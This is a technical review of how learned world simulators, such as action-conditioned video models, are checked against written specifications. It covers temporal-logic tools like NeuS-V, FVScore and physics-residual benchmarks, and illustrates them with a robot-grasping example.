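# Verifying that learned world simulators match real-world specifications

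## Learned simulators, specifications and what it means for the two to match

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on data, such as video, robot logs or weather records, to generate what happens next in a scene or system. The user supplies a starting point, which may be a photograph, a few seconds of footage or a table of measurements, and often adds a line of text or a list of actions. The network returns a continuation, called a *rollout*, as video, sound or numbers such as the wind speed at each point on a map. Engineers now test robot and vehicle software inside these simulators, so it matters whether the objects and people in a rollout behave as a written description of them requires, and whether the real ones do too.

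Consider a robot arm above a table with a piece of fruit on it. The arm comes down, the gripper closes slightly to one side of the fruit, and the fruit stays on the table. A learned simulator receives the first camera image and the same motor commands, and produces a clip in which the fingers close on the fruit and lift it. The case is a real one, which Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, found when they compared simulators with recordings of real robots. (The distances given below are illustrative.)

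### How a learned simulator differs from a physics engine

A simulator that takes a sequence of actions as input is *action-conditioned*, and people usually speak of a *world model* when a robot or a tester relies on one for predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, describe its working in two steps. An encoder compresses everything observed and done so far, the history $h_t$, into an internal state $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training has set. A second component then gives a probability distribution over the next internal state and the next observation, given the action $a_t$:

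$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

To make a rollout, the program draws a next state from this distribution, feeds in the next action, and repeats. An error in an early step becomes part of the input to every later one.

The internal state $z_t$ summarizes past data and isn't guaranteed to contain the fruit's position. Some world models don't produce pictures. MuZero, a planning system that Wang and colleagues include in their survey, predicts rewards, values and good moves. These predictions are enough to choose an action, but a specification about fruit can't be applied to them.

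A hand-written physics engine does the same job using explicit rules. A programmer gives the fruit a shape, a mass and a coefficient of friction. The engine uses the geometry to work out whether the gripper's fingers touch the fruit, and the laws of motion to work out what happens if they do. When the simulated gripper picks up a fruit that the real one misses, an engineer can search the files for the wrong number, perhaps a fruit position that is two centimetres too far left because the camera was badly calibrated. A video network has no line of code for friction and no variable named "fruit". Wang and colleagues write that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises from them. People build learned simulators anyway, largely because contact, cloth and liquids are so hard to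 model by hand.

A competent driver or operator usually chose the actions in the training logs. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting model is reliable only for the combinations of situation and action that this person produced. A robot's *policy*, the rule or network that chooses its actions, will try others. This "action-coverage gap" is one plausible explanation for the false lift. If nearly every recorded closing of the gripper ended with fruit in it, a lift is a good statistical guess even when the gripper misses.

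### Verification and validation

A *specification* is a written statement of what the simulated objects, people or physical quantities must be or do. For the fruit, it might require that solid bodies never pass through one another, that a fruit nobody and nothing is holding stays on the table or falls, and that the fruit keeps its size and shape. A *condition* is a part of the specification that is precise enough for a program or a judge to decide whether it is met, or by how much. An example is "In the last frame, the lowest point of the fruit is more than five centimetres above the table."

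Engineers have long distinguished between verifying a simulation and validating it. The US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation (DoD, 2024) defines *verification* as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. It defines *validation* as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. *MandS for TandE Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), illustrates verification with the example of checking that a simulation meant to add two numbers does add them.

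These terms need some adjustment before they fit a neural network. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines verification as establishing that a computer program correctly implements a model that someone worked out beforehand from the causal structure of the system. It distinguishes these models from those developed purely from data, such as regressions. A learned simulator is of the second kind. Its code can be free of errors, and the simulator can still show fruit rising when it should fall.

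The remaining option is to compare the simulator's outputs with a written specification, which is what "verification" means from here on. This provides less assurance than inspecting equations can. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles call for manufacturers who use simulation to analyse the code, compare results with exact solutions where these exist, and estimate numerical errors. The stated aim is assurance that the simulation will not behave unrealistically on inputs that nobody can test. Inspecting equations can provide some of that assurance, but inspecting outputs can't, because a thousand rollouts that meet the specification are evidence only about those rollouts and, if the extrapolation can be justified separately, about similar ones. Conclusions beyond those cases would require a proof about the network itself.

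Validation carries over more easily, together with its most important rule, which is that a model is valid for a purpose and never in general. Sargent has developers settle, for each question that the model is to answer, which output matters and how far it may stray from the real system:

$$L \le y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{real}} \le U$$

The limits $L$ and $U$ define the acceptable range of accuracy, and the developers should set them before they build the model or very early on. A simulator that places fruit to within two centimetres may be accurate enough to produce images for training a fruit detector, but it is not accurate enough to determine whether a gripper that passes one centimetre from the fruit will pick it up. DOT&E therefore requires a new round of verification, validation and approval for each new use of an approved simulation, though the existing paperwork can shorten the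 process. The European Union similarly requires the manufacturer to justify why the tolerated gap between simulation and reality is acceptable for the objective of the test.

Sargent adds that a model is invalid for its intended domain if it is too inaccurate under any one set of conditions in that domain, but accuracy under many sets does not guarantee that it is valid throughout. General video generators also depart from the recommended order of work, since their makers often train them before anyone has named a use. Whoever adapts the generator to robots or cars then has to specify the purpose, the output of interest and the limits. Calling a world model "validated" without stating the use means very little.

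### Three questions about one clip

A report that a simulator "matches its specification" or "obeys physics" may answer any of three questions, and the fruit example shows how they differ.

The clip meets every requirement of the written specification listed above. The fingers close on both sides of the fruit, and the fruit rises with the hand, keeps its shape, and does not pass through any other object.

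*Does the output agree with the world?* It doesn't. The real fruit never left the table.

A clip can obey every law of mechanics and still be false. The laws determine what happens next only given a complete state, including every position, depth, mass and force, and one photograph leaves much of that open. A slightly smaller fruit two centimetres nearer the camera would give almost the same first image, and in that scene the same commands may well end in a lift. The clip would then be physically correct, but for a slightly different scene. The simulated hand may also drift two centimetres from where the commands would take it, in which case the clip is physically correct for different commands. Requiring the hand to follow the commanded path would detect the drift but not the misplaced fruit, because that clip shows nothing impossible and is wrong only about the particular table it is meant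 to represent.

A specification can itself be wrong about the world. Suppose someone watches a string of successful trials and adds the line "whenever the fingers close within three centimetres of the fruit, the fruit comes up". Now the false clip passes and the recording of the real event fails. Sargent's scheme covers this kind of mistake under conceptual model validation, which checks whether the theories and assumptions behind a model are correct and reasonable for its purpose. An easy first test of a specification is to run its conditions on real recordings. If real footage fails a condition, either the condition is wrong or the program that measures it is. This can happen even with a condition that looks safe, such as "the fruit keeps its shape", which holds for an apple but fails for a ripe fig between steel fingers.

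To show how the answers depend on one another, let $S$ be the set of histories that the specification allows, $W$ the set of histories that the real scene could produce from this start under these commands, and $r$ the rollout.

- The rollout meets the specification if $r \in S$.
- It agrees with the world if $r \in W$, or if it comes close enough for the intended use.
- The specification is true if $W \subseteq S$.

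If the specification is true and the rollout breaks it, then $r \notin W$, so the simulator has produced something that could not have happened. A rollout that meets the specification may still be outside $W$, because $S$ is normally far larger than $W$. The lifted fruit, for example, is in $S$ but not in $W$. Checks against a true specification can therefore expose a bad rollout but can't certify a good one, unless the specification is so complete that it allows only what would really happen, in which case there would be little need for a learned simulator.

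When outputs vary at random, testers have to compare statistics such as means and variances over many runs, because a simulator can get the frequency of outcomes wrong even if every rollout is possible. Suppose a real gripper misses the object in four out of ten tries from what appears to be the same starting state, while the simulator shows a successful lift every time. Each simulated lift is possible on its own, but the simulator overstates the success rate.

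Visual realism is a separate property, and it is among the easier ones to score. One common measure, Fréchet Video Distance, compares statistics of generated clips with those of real ones, but it does not measure whether the generated world responded correctly to a given action. When Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving simulators, the one that ranked higher on visual quality ranked lower on following the commanded actions. Two models are a small sample, but they show that the rankings can differ. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, also warns that a visually perfect video may be physically impossible. The fruit clip is harder to catch because what it shows is physically possible.

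### Who needs the answer

Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a world model, learning from its rollouts, and using it to evaluate something else. The false lift causes a different problem in each case. A robot that plans by comparing actions in the simulator will choose this grasp and fail to lift the object. A policy trained on rollouts may learn that near misses are rewarded and keep making them after training. A tester who runs someone else's policy in the simulator will count a failure as a success, and may report the wrong score before any real robot has moved.

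Regulations now cover this kind of testing, at least for vehicles. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The European rules are more detailed and let the approving authority run its own physical tests of the simulation tools.

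It is less clear how a learned simulator could satisfy such criteria. Oefinger and colleagues observe that the established procedures all assume a physics-based simulator, with an independent ground truth to check it against. They call the gap between simulation and reality immeasurable for a fully generative model, because it produces futures that nobody has recorded. That is too strong as a general claim. On the fruit table, a camera recorded what the real gripper did, so the gap there is measurable, and the highest of their five levels of evidence is a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. The problem remains for starting states and actions that have no recording.

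A safety argument requires causal knowledge as well. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, while the person making the safety case needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates. The argument must also state its assumptions, uncertainty and operating limits, which most world models do not represent.

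Several kinds of evidence help answer these questions. Programs that test conditions, measurements of physical laws in generated video, and human or AI judges are mostly used to check whether a rollout meets a specification. Experiments with hidden properties, such as the weight of a closed box, test what happens when the first image does not determine the outcome. Sound, simulated people, and numerical models of weather or fluids need their own specifications and measurements. Agreement with the world can be tested directly by comparing rollouts with recordings of the same event, or more coarsely by checking whether decisions that succeed in the simulator also succeed outside it. Error bounds and formal proofs are meant to extend a result beyond the tested cases, but they depend on assumptions that also need checking. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which would require a proof that an AI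 system is safe relative to a world model and a specification, needs a good answer to all three questions.

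## Turning a written description into conditions a program can test

A program can't test a description like "The robot picks up the fruit and puts it in the bowl" until somebody breaks it into conditions that are each true or false of a picture.

The sentence is about one gripper, one fruit and one bowl. Two *propositions*, statements that are true or false of a single frame, cover most of it: "the gripper holds the fruit" and "the fruit is in the bowl". Neither uses the verb "picks up", because picking something up takes more than one frame. The propositions must also be true in the right order, so the gripper must hold the fruit in some frame, and the fruit must be in the bowl in that frame or a later one.

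The test also needs assumptions, such as that the fruit starts on the table and that the commands include a grasp. A clip that opens with the fruit already in the bowl doesn't meet them, and a good program reports "not applicable" instead of a pass. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, write assumptions in the same formal language as requirements. In their models of highway traffic, one formula keeps a stationary car in place for the whole sequence. Others specify one car's position relative to another, using operators for front, back, left and right. The test needs tolerances too, which somebody has to set. For example, "in the bowl" might mean that the fruit's centre stays at least one centimetre below the rim for half a second.

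### Temporal logic

*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Khare, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation*, define them over the frames of a video:

- *Eventually* $p$, written $F\,p$: $p$ is true in at least one frame.
- *Always* $p$, written $G\,p$: $p$ is true in every frame.
- $p$ *until* $q$, written $p\;U\,q$: $q$ is true in some frame, and $p$ is true in every frame before it.

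The fruit sentence becomes

$$F(\text{hold} \land F\,\text{bowl})$$

In some frame the gripper holds the fruit, and in that frame or a later one the fruit is in the bowl.

The operators can also carry time limits. Khare and colleagues write "a dog leaves the scene" in three ways for a five-second video. The loosest is $\text{dog}\;U\,(G\,\neg\text{dog})$, which means the dog is visible until some moment and never again. Adding the interval $[0.5, 1]$ to the "until" puts the departure in the second half of the clip, and $[0.6, 0.6]$ puts it at exactly three seconds. The English sentence fits all three formulas, so whoever writes the formula has to choose which timing to require.

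A clip may also stop while the gripper is still carrying the fruit. The condition "eventually in the bowl" is then false, although a longer rollout might have made it true.

### By how much a condition holds

*Signal temporal logic* applies the same operators to measured quantities such as heights and speeds. Besides a yes or no, it gives a *robustness* value, which is positive when the condition holds, negative when it fails, and further from zero the further the measurement is from the limit. For a basic condition such as "height above 5 cm", the robustness in each frame is the height minus 5 cm. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the values they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign.

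Suppose a tracker puts the fruit 0, 2, 6 and 8 cm above the table in four successive frames. The condition "eventually above 5 cm" then has robustness

$$\max(-5, -3, 1, 3) = 3 \text{ cm}$$

If the tracker is never wrong by more than 2 cm, the verdict is correct, because only an error of at least 3 cm could change it. If the fruit had risen only to 6 cm, the margin would have been 1 cm and the test would have been inconclusive.

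In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this logic to describe dangerous situations for testing automated cars. In their sudden-braking scenario, the car in front must decelerate at more than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene. The braking counts as visible to the car behind once it has exceeded 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. From 0.6 seconds after the visible braking begins, the car behind must stay more than half a metre back, keep to its lane and avoid collisions. The 0.4-second requirement replaced a threshold on single instants, which reacted to jitter in the generated trajectories.

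All these quantities are computed from trajectories in metres and seconds. A video model outputs only pixels, so a separate step must first estimate the trajectories from them.

### NeuS-V: a formula, a detector and a model checker

Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for generated video in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*. Their system, NeuS-V, uses the prompt that produced the video as its specification and works in five steps.

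1. Two language models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, turn the prompt into propositions and a temporal-logic formula. They do this four times, for the existence of the objects, their spatial relations, their actions, and the prompt as a whole.
2. A vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that answers questions about images, looks at three frames at a time and answers yes or no on whether each proposition is present. The probability that it assigns to its answer, after a calibration step, becomes the confidence $c_i$ in proposition $i$.
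3. A program builds a probabilistic automaton, a graph whose states are the possible combinations of true and false propositions at each point in the video.
4. A model checker called STORM computes the probability that a path through this graph satisfies the formula.
5. The system places that probability within the distribution of results from many other generated videos, and averages over the four formulas.

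The probability of moving to a state $q'$ in the third step is a product:

$$\delta(q, q') = \prod_{i \text{ true in } q'} c_i \prod_{i \text{ false in } q'} (1 - c_i)$$

If the VLM assigns 80% confidence to a cyclist turning, 90% to the cyclist avoiding an obstacle, and 100% to everything else, the state in which both are true gets probability 0.72. Multiplying the confidences this way treats the VLM's answers as independent. The fifth step then turns the probability into a published score that is closer to a ranking against other videos.

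To test the NeuS-V score, Sharan and colleagues had four video generators produce clips for 160 prompts. Twenty people rated how well each clip matched its prompt, with instructions to ignore visual quality. The Pearson correlation between score and rating, which is 1 for perfect linear agreement and 0 for none, ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 depending on the generator. For prompts with three temporal operators it ranged from −0.01 to 0.78, but there were only twenty such prompts, so both figures are very uncertain. On real footage, NeuS-V scores averaged 0.82 for videos with the right caption and 0.30 for videos with a wrong one.

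### A worked example

Suppose a detector looks at four frames of the fruit clip and returns these confidences:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper holds the fruit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fruit is in the bowl | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the detections are independent, $F(\text{hold} \land F\,\text{bowl})$ can come true in two ways. The fruit may be in the bowl in frame 4, with probability 0.9, and then a hold in any of the four frames is enough. The chance of at least one hold is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.9856$. Or the fruit is in the bowl in frame 3 but not in frame 4, with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and there is a hold in one of the first three frames, with probability 0.982. Together:

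$$0.9 \times 0.9856 + 0.01 \times 0.982 \approx 0.90$$

Suppose the fruit is actually on the table behind a glass bowl, but from the camera's angle the detector classifies it as inside. The calculation still gives 0.90, when the right answer is zero. The opposite error is just as serious. If the robot's hand hides part of the bowl in frame 4 and the confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the result falls to about 0.36, even if the fruit is in the bowl.

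Correlated errors are harder to notice because each confidence can be reasonable by itself. Without assuming independence, the eight numbers in the table only place the probability between 0.80 and 1.00. That range is tolerable for four frames, but it widens quickly with longer clips. If "the fruit is whole" has confidence 0.95 in each of 32 frames, multiplication gives "always whole" a probability of $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$. But if the 5% reflects a single doubt about the lighting that affects every frame alike, the correct probability is 0.95. For "eventually", assuming independence can make the probability too high. If a detector gives "in the bowl" a confidence of 0.05 in each of 32 frames for a fruit that never leaves the table, the calculated probability that the fruit reaches the bowl is 0.81.

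Do, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FVScore*, found the first of these effects when they tested NeuS-V on other videos. Its correlation with human ratings was between 0.15 and 0.26 on four benchmarks, well below the original figures, and most of its scores on the newest videos were between 0 and 0.2. Doubling the number of frames lowered the correlation to about 0.1 on the two benchmarks where they tried it. More evidence should make a test better, so this drop suggests a problem with the arithmetic.

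Their own system replaces the strict operators with softer ones. "Always" becomes the average confidence over the frames, and "eventually" becomes the highest confidence in any frame. To compare the two kinds of operator on their benchmark of complicated prompts, they switched off the system's last step, which filters out minor violations. The correlation was 0.55 with soft operators and 0.09 with strict ones. With the filter on, the full system's correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.73 across the four benchmarks.

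For checking a simulator, though, the soft version can hide brief violations. If a fruit passes through the side of the bowl in two frames out of 64, "always solid" is false, but the average is still about 0.97. The filter is also a problem, because it uses a language model to discard violations that viewers would consider negligible. That makes sense for judging films, but a robot tester needs to know when a gripper stops one centimetre short of the fruit, even though this may look fine to viewers.

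### Repairing and steering videos with a formula

A failed formula can show where a video went wrong. *We'll Fix it in Post* (Choi, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuS-E, a repair system built on NeuS-V. NeuS-E sets the confidence in each proposition to 1 in turn and recomputes the probability of the whole formula. The weakest proposition is the one whose correction raises that probability most. A similar search finds the frame where the correction would help most, and the system cuts the video there and generates a new ending. NeuS-V scores rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for the generator Gen-3, from 0.58 to 0.81 for Pika 2.2, and from 0.50 to 0.63 for CogVideoX-5B.

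Using NeuS-V both to guide the repairs and to grade them is circular. Choi and colleagues answer that the system uses the weak proposition only to find the fault and never maximises the score. But the process stops once the score passes 0.7, so the score partly determines which version the user gets. The outside evidence is more convincing. Pika's average score on an independent benchmark rose from 0.39 to 0.51. In blind comparisons, people preferred the repaired video about half the time, and many of the remaining answers were neutral.

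*ObjectAlign* (2025) applies a related idea to edited video. It combines learned measures of visual similarity with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical requirements can all hold at once. When an object is inconsistent in some frames, it replaces those frames with interpolated ones.

Khare and colleagues use the formula while the video is being generated. They turn it into a score that responds smoothly to small changes, and adjust the generator's attention to raise that score. Five open video models satisfied between 8.6% and 35.9% of 220 timed specifications without this adjustment, and between 26.8% and 46.8% with it. Prompts that called for three objects to enter in a given order succeeded only about 12% of the time even with the adjustment. A VLM judged what was visible in 21 frames of each clip, so its mistakes affect all these percentages.

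### Simulators that are programs

Much of this trouble disappears if the simulator is a program whose variables a tester can read. Language models can now write such programs, which are a useful comparison even though they are not learned simulators.

*Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written description, such as one of a warehouse with robots and chargers, into a simulator. DEVS, the Discrete Event System Specification, is a way of building simulators from components that change state at definite moments and communicate only through declared ports. The simulator writes a *trace*, a list of records that each contain a time, a component, the type of event and its details.

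Chen and colleagues test a simulator by checking its trace, the record of events from a run, against two groups of rules. Comparing the code with a reference solution would fail good simulators, because a description leaves choices open and can have several correct programs. Comparing totals, such as the number of deliveries in a day, could miss errors in how a simulator behaves. The first group of rules covers single components, for example whether waiting and service times in a queue follow the stated timing. The second covers cause and effect between components, for example that no effect comes before its cause. The behavioural score is the average of the two groups' pass rates, and it is zero for a run that crashes, times out or writes records in the wrong format.

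Checking format separately from behaviour mattered because the simulators generated with Llama-4-17B ran and wrote valid traces in every test, yet scored 0.31 on behaviour, compared with 0.87 for those generated with GPT-5.2. The rules came from existing open-source simulators. The descriptions were unusually strict, so ordinary business prose would leave more for the language model to fill in.

In *WorldAgent* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent expands the user's prompt into a structured specification and builds the three-dimensional scene in the graphics program Blender. For a flooded hotel corridor, one entry in the specification assigns the water to a particular fluid solver, gives frames 80 to 150 as the interval to inspect, and sets an "acceptance predicate" that requires the liquid to cross three steps of 0.15 metres and fall to the lower hall. Before starting the computationally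 intensive simulation, the agent checks that every mandatory requirement has a testable predicate and a source of evidence. A requirement that lacks either stays "unverified", and a scene with an unverified requirement can't pass.

Eight kinds of check follow. Four concern the static scene: the relative sizes of objects, unwanted overlap, support, and whether a person could walk the required routes. The others concern causal order, numerical breakdown, contact during motion, and behaviour specific to a material, such as water that loses volume. For overlap, the agent requires

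$$\text{dist}(i, j) \ge -\epsilon$$

where the distance between two surfaces is negative if one has penetrated the other, and $\epsilon$ allows only for numerical noise.

On 13 long prompts, the worst penetration in WorldAgent's scenes averaged 0.06% of the scene's diagonal, or about 6 millimetres in a room ten metres across. The best competing agent averaged 0.11%, and the same language model without the framework averaged 0.67%. The comparison also included two video generators, which have no penetration score because they produce no surfaces to measure.

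Programs are easier to check than pixels mainly because their state can be read directly. A program has a variable for the fruit's position and can report a collision on the far side of the bowl, where no camera would see it. It also identifies each fruit consistently from frame to frame. But a readable state doesn't make the simulation accurate. A program with the wrong friction coefficient can pass every check above and still lift a fruit that the real gripper would drop. The section on formal proof discusses whether simulators written as programs can be proved correct.

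### Mistranslation, vague words and missing conditions

A translation from English into logic can be wrong without producing a visible error. Suppose a language model translates "the gripper holds the fruit, then it is in the bowl" as $\text{hold}\;U\,\text{bowl}$. This formula requires the gripper to be holding the fruit from the first frame, so with the confidences in the table, the probability drops from 0.90 to about 0.07. A translation that ignores the order, "eventually held and eventually in the bowl", still gives 0.90. This second mistake shows only when someone plays the clip backwards, so that the robot takes the fruit out of the bowl. The version without an order still gives 0.90, while the correct one gives 0.25.

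The formal conditions in published systems don't always match the descriptions they came from. Choi and colleagues translate "a few seconds later" with the operator "next", which means the very next step. The appendix of Sharan and colleagues defines "A until B" so that B must remain true forever after, which the usual definition doesn't require. One of their example formulas also requires the cyclists to stay in front of the car throughout the video, a condition that isn't in the prompt.

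Do and colleagues had people check the propositions their system extracted from prompts, and 96% to 97% were faithful. Even at that rate, about half of specifications with twenty propositions would contain at least one error if the errors were independent.

Zeng and colleagues use a type checker to catch some errors in specifications drafted by a language model. It rejects unknown quantities, impossible accelerations and intervals beyond the end of the scene. It also rejects any specification whose "attack" is already present in the original traffic, because such a condition tests nothing. The language model has up to three attempts to fix a rejected specification. But the type checker can't detect when a well-formed formula differs from what the user meant.

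Some words have no single translation. Even "hard braking" became 3.5 m/s² only because somebody chose that number. "The robot handles the fruit carefully" might become a limit on speed near the fruit, on the height from which it drops, or on the force of the grip, which a video doesn't show. Whether a poster, a mannequin or a hand at the edge of the picture counts as a "person" depends on the boundary the detector learned in training. "Harm" is harder to translate, because an injury may appear a day later or leave no visible mark, and whether an action caused it depends on what would have happened otherwise. "No robot part touches a person at more than 0.2 metres per second" is testable, but it misses other harms, such as a robot blocking a fire exit.

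Missing conditions are perhaps the most common problem, because people leave out what they take for granted. The fruit formula accepts a clip in which the fruit vanishes from the gripper and another one appears in the bowl. Sharan and colleagues acknowledge that NeuS-V doesn't penalize things nobody asked for. Do and colleagues therefore have a language model propose unstated conditions based on what happens in the video: the number of objects stays the same, effects have causes, and a process that has started reaches its end. With the filter for minor violations switched off, using only invariants such as the constant count gave a correlation of 0.19 with human ratings of physical common sense, and using the full set of conditions gave 0.33. Reviewers considered 83% to 89% of the added conditions faithful, so some of the reported failures will be false alarms.

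Even with a perfect formula, the model checker proves only that a probability follows from the detector's confidences and the assumption of independence. It proves nothing about the detector itself. Sharan and colleagues calibrated theirs on 40,000 pairs of still photographs and captions, making the wrong pairs by swapping in a caption from a different picture. This kind of calibration can help show when a VLM is reliable at telling a kitchen from a dog, but it is little help in deciding whether a steel finger is touching a fruit or is a centimetre away. When they tried a different VLM, with one frame per question, and kept the same kind of formulas and the same model checker, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.16 for Pika's videos and from 0.32 to −0.02 for CogVideoX's.

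## Measuring physical laws in generated video

A vision model may accurately outline a steel finger in every frame even when a VLM can't tell whether the finger is touching a fruit. Several research groups therefore use vision models mainly to locate objects, and check the physics by calculation. For a dropped ball, a program finds the ball in each frame, records its height, and compares the heights with those required by the law of falling bodies. The *residual* is the amount by which the measured quantities deviate from the required relation.

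### From pixels to a residual

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to mechanics, optics, liquids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension. Each test has five steps.

1. An image generator draws the first frame of an experiment, such as a ball held above a floor, and a prompt describes how the experiment should proceed.
2. The video model under test generates a clip from the frame and the prompt.
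3. A segmentation model, SAM 2, outlines the objects, and a tracker, CoTracker3, follows chosen points on them. Other routines fit lines to light rays or find the surface of a liquid.
4. A program turns the outlines and tracks into positions, angles, periods or liquid levels.
5. The program computes the residual $e$ and converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

Most of the scores use the same formula:

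$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

The error scale $a$ is the residual at which the score drops to one half. It differs from task to task, which matters a great deal.

A ball that falls from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 in three equal intervals of time. Suppose a generated ball covers 20, 50 and 80 pixels instead of 20, 60 and 100. The second and third distances are 17% and 20% too short. The root mean square of these errors is 0.18, and with an error scale of 0.10 the score is 0.35. But each distance is 30 pixels longer than the one before, so the ball accelerates steadily. The distances are wrong only because the ball was already moving when the fall began. The free-fall task also scores how steady the acceleration is, on which this ball would get full marks, and averages the two scores.

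### Ratios that cancel the unknowns

Gravity can't be measured directly in most generated videos because nobody knows how many pixels make a metre or how much time in the scene passes between frames. If a clip shows an otherwise correct fall at half speed, gravity appears four times too weak.

Gao and colleagues get around the problem with ratios. A ball thrown at speed $v$ and at 45 degrees, which lands at the height it started from, reaches a maximum height $H$ and a range $R$:

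$$H = \frac{v^2 \sin^2 45^\circ}{2g} = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2 \sin 90^\circ}{g} = \frac{v^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The speed and gravity cancel, and because $H$ and $R$ are both in pixels, so does the scale of the picture.

A program can check some physical laws without knowing the video's frame rate. For small swings, a pendulum's period is $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, so two pendulums of equal length must have equal periods, even if one bob is much heavier. The program can count both periods in frames. A ball that rolls without slipping must move at speed $v = \omega r$, where $\omega$ is its angular speed and $r$ is its radius. The program measures $v$ in pixels per frame, $\omega$ in radians per frame from a mark on the ball, and $r$ in pixels, so both sides of the equation are in pixels per frame.

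For two pendulums of different lengths, the square of the ratio of periods should equal the ratio of lengths:

$$e = \left| \frac{(T_1/T_2)^2}{L_1/L_2} - 1 \right|$$

Suppose one string is four times as long as the other. Its period should be twice as long, but the program measures a period ratio of 1.7. Then $1.7^2 = 2.89$, which is 72% of the required 4, so the error is 0.28. With the task's error scale of 0.20, the score is $1/(1 + 0.28/0.20) \approx 0.42$.

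These ratio tests cannot detect a wrong value of $g$. A ball thrown at 45 degrees has $H/R = 1/4$ on the Moon as well as on Earth, so a simulator with lunar gravity would pass every test in this part of the section. That may be acceptable for a film, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs a simulator with the correct $g$.

### How video models score

The Last Exam has 40 tasks, and Gao and colleagues ran eight video models on each of them four times, for 1,280 clips. Before the physics counts, a VLM gives each clip a consistency score $C$ out of 100 for whether the objects persist and the required event is visible. The total combines this with the physics score $P$:

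$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P \quad \text{if } C \ge 80, \qquad S = 0.15\,C \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Seedance 2.5 did best, with an average of 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.81. On some tasks, scores differed sharply between models. In one, two charged balls on strings should push each other apart and settle symmetrically. Seedance and MiniMax scored over 97 on this task, and none of the other six models scored more than 15.

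The models did surprisingly poorly on free fall. Every model's clips passed the consistency screen, but the average total score was only 26.61. More than half of that came from the consistency term, and the physics score alone averaged 13.88. In the communicating-vessels task, where liquid in a U-shaped tube should settle at the same level on both sides, every model scored above 93.

The scores are much weaker evidence than they appear to be that video models have learned hydrostatics and not gravity, because the two tasks use different error scales. For free fall the scale is 0.10, so a 10% error halves the score. For the vessels it is 1.0, and the program divides the difference in levels by at least the full height of the picture. If the two levels came to rest a tenth of the picture's height apart, which a viewer would easily notice, the video would still score about 96 points, well within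 the range of the models' actual scores.

To check the measuring programs, Gao and colleagues made 480 animations that follow the required laws exactly. These got an average physics score of 97.53, which is good evidence that the formulas and extraction routines work on clean pictures. But the animations are two-dimensional drawings, which are easier to track than a generated ball that blurs or changes shape.

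Gao and colleagues also compared their physics scores with human rankings of 917 pairs of clips from the same task. With ties allowed, the scores agreed with a person's ranking 51.58% of the time, compared with 43.40% for a VLM that scored the clips directly. Two people agreed with each other only 56.60% of the time, which limits how closely any score can match human rankings.

### Two objects under one law

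A block sliding down a ramp looks plausible at almost any speed, because viewers can't see how rough the surface is. Two blocks of different mass on identical ramps make a better test, because they must reach the bottom together. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) built their benchmark from such pairs. They filmed real experiments, edited the experimenter and apparatus out of each first frame, and had six video generators continue from there. The 529 scenes cover eight phenomena, including bouncing, sliding, rolling, collisions, pendulums and springs.

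Each law supplies one quantity per object, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and the two should be equal. For most phenomena the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

The best generator, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.419, while real recordings scored between 0.88 and 1.00 depending on the phenomenon. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common benchmark of visual quality. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-2.5 scored higher than the 2-billion-parameter version on pendulums but lower on bouncing.

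The formula is lenient, giving 0.67 even when one quantity is twice the other. If all clips were alike, an average of 0.42 would require a nearly fourfold mismatch, which seems too large to be the full explanation. The average is probably this low because Thozhiyoor and colleagues give zero to clips in which the objects don't move in the expected direction. The averages therefore combine two failures, not performing the experiment and performing it with the wrong physics, and readers can't tell from the averages alone how much each contributes.

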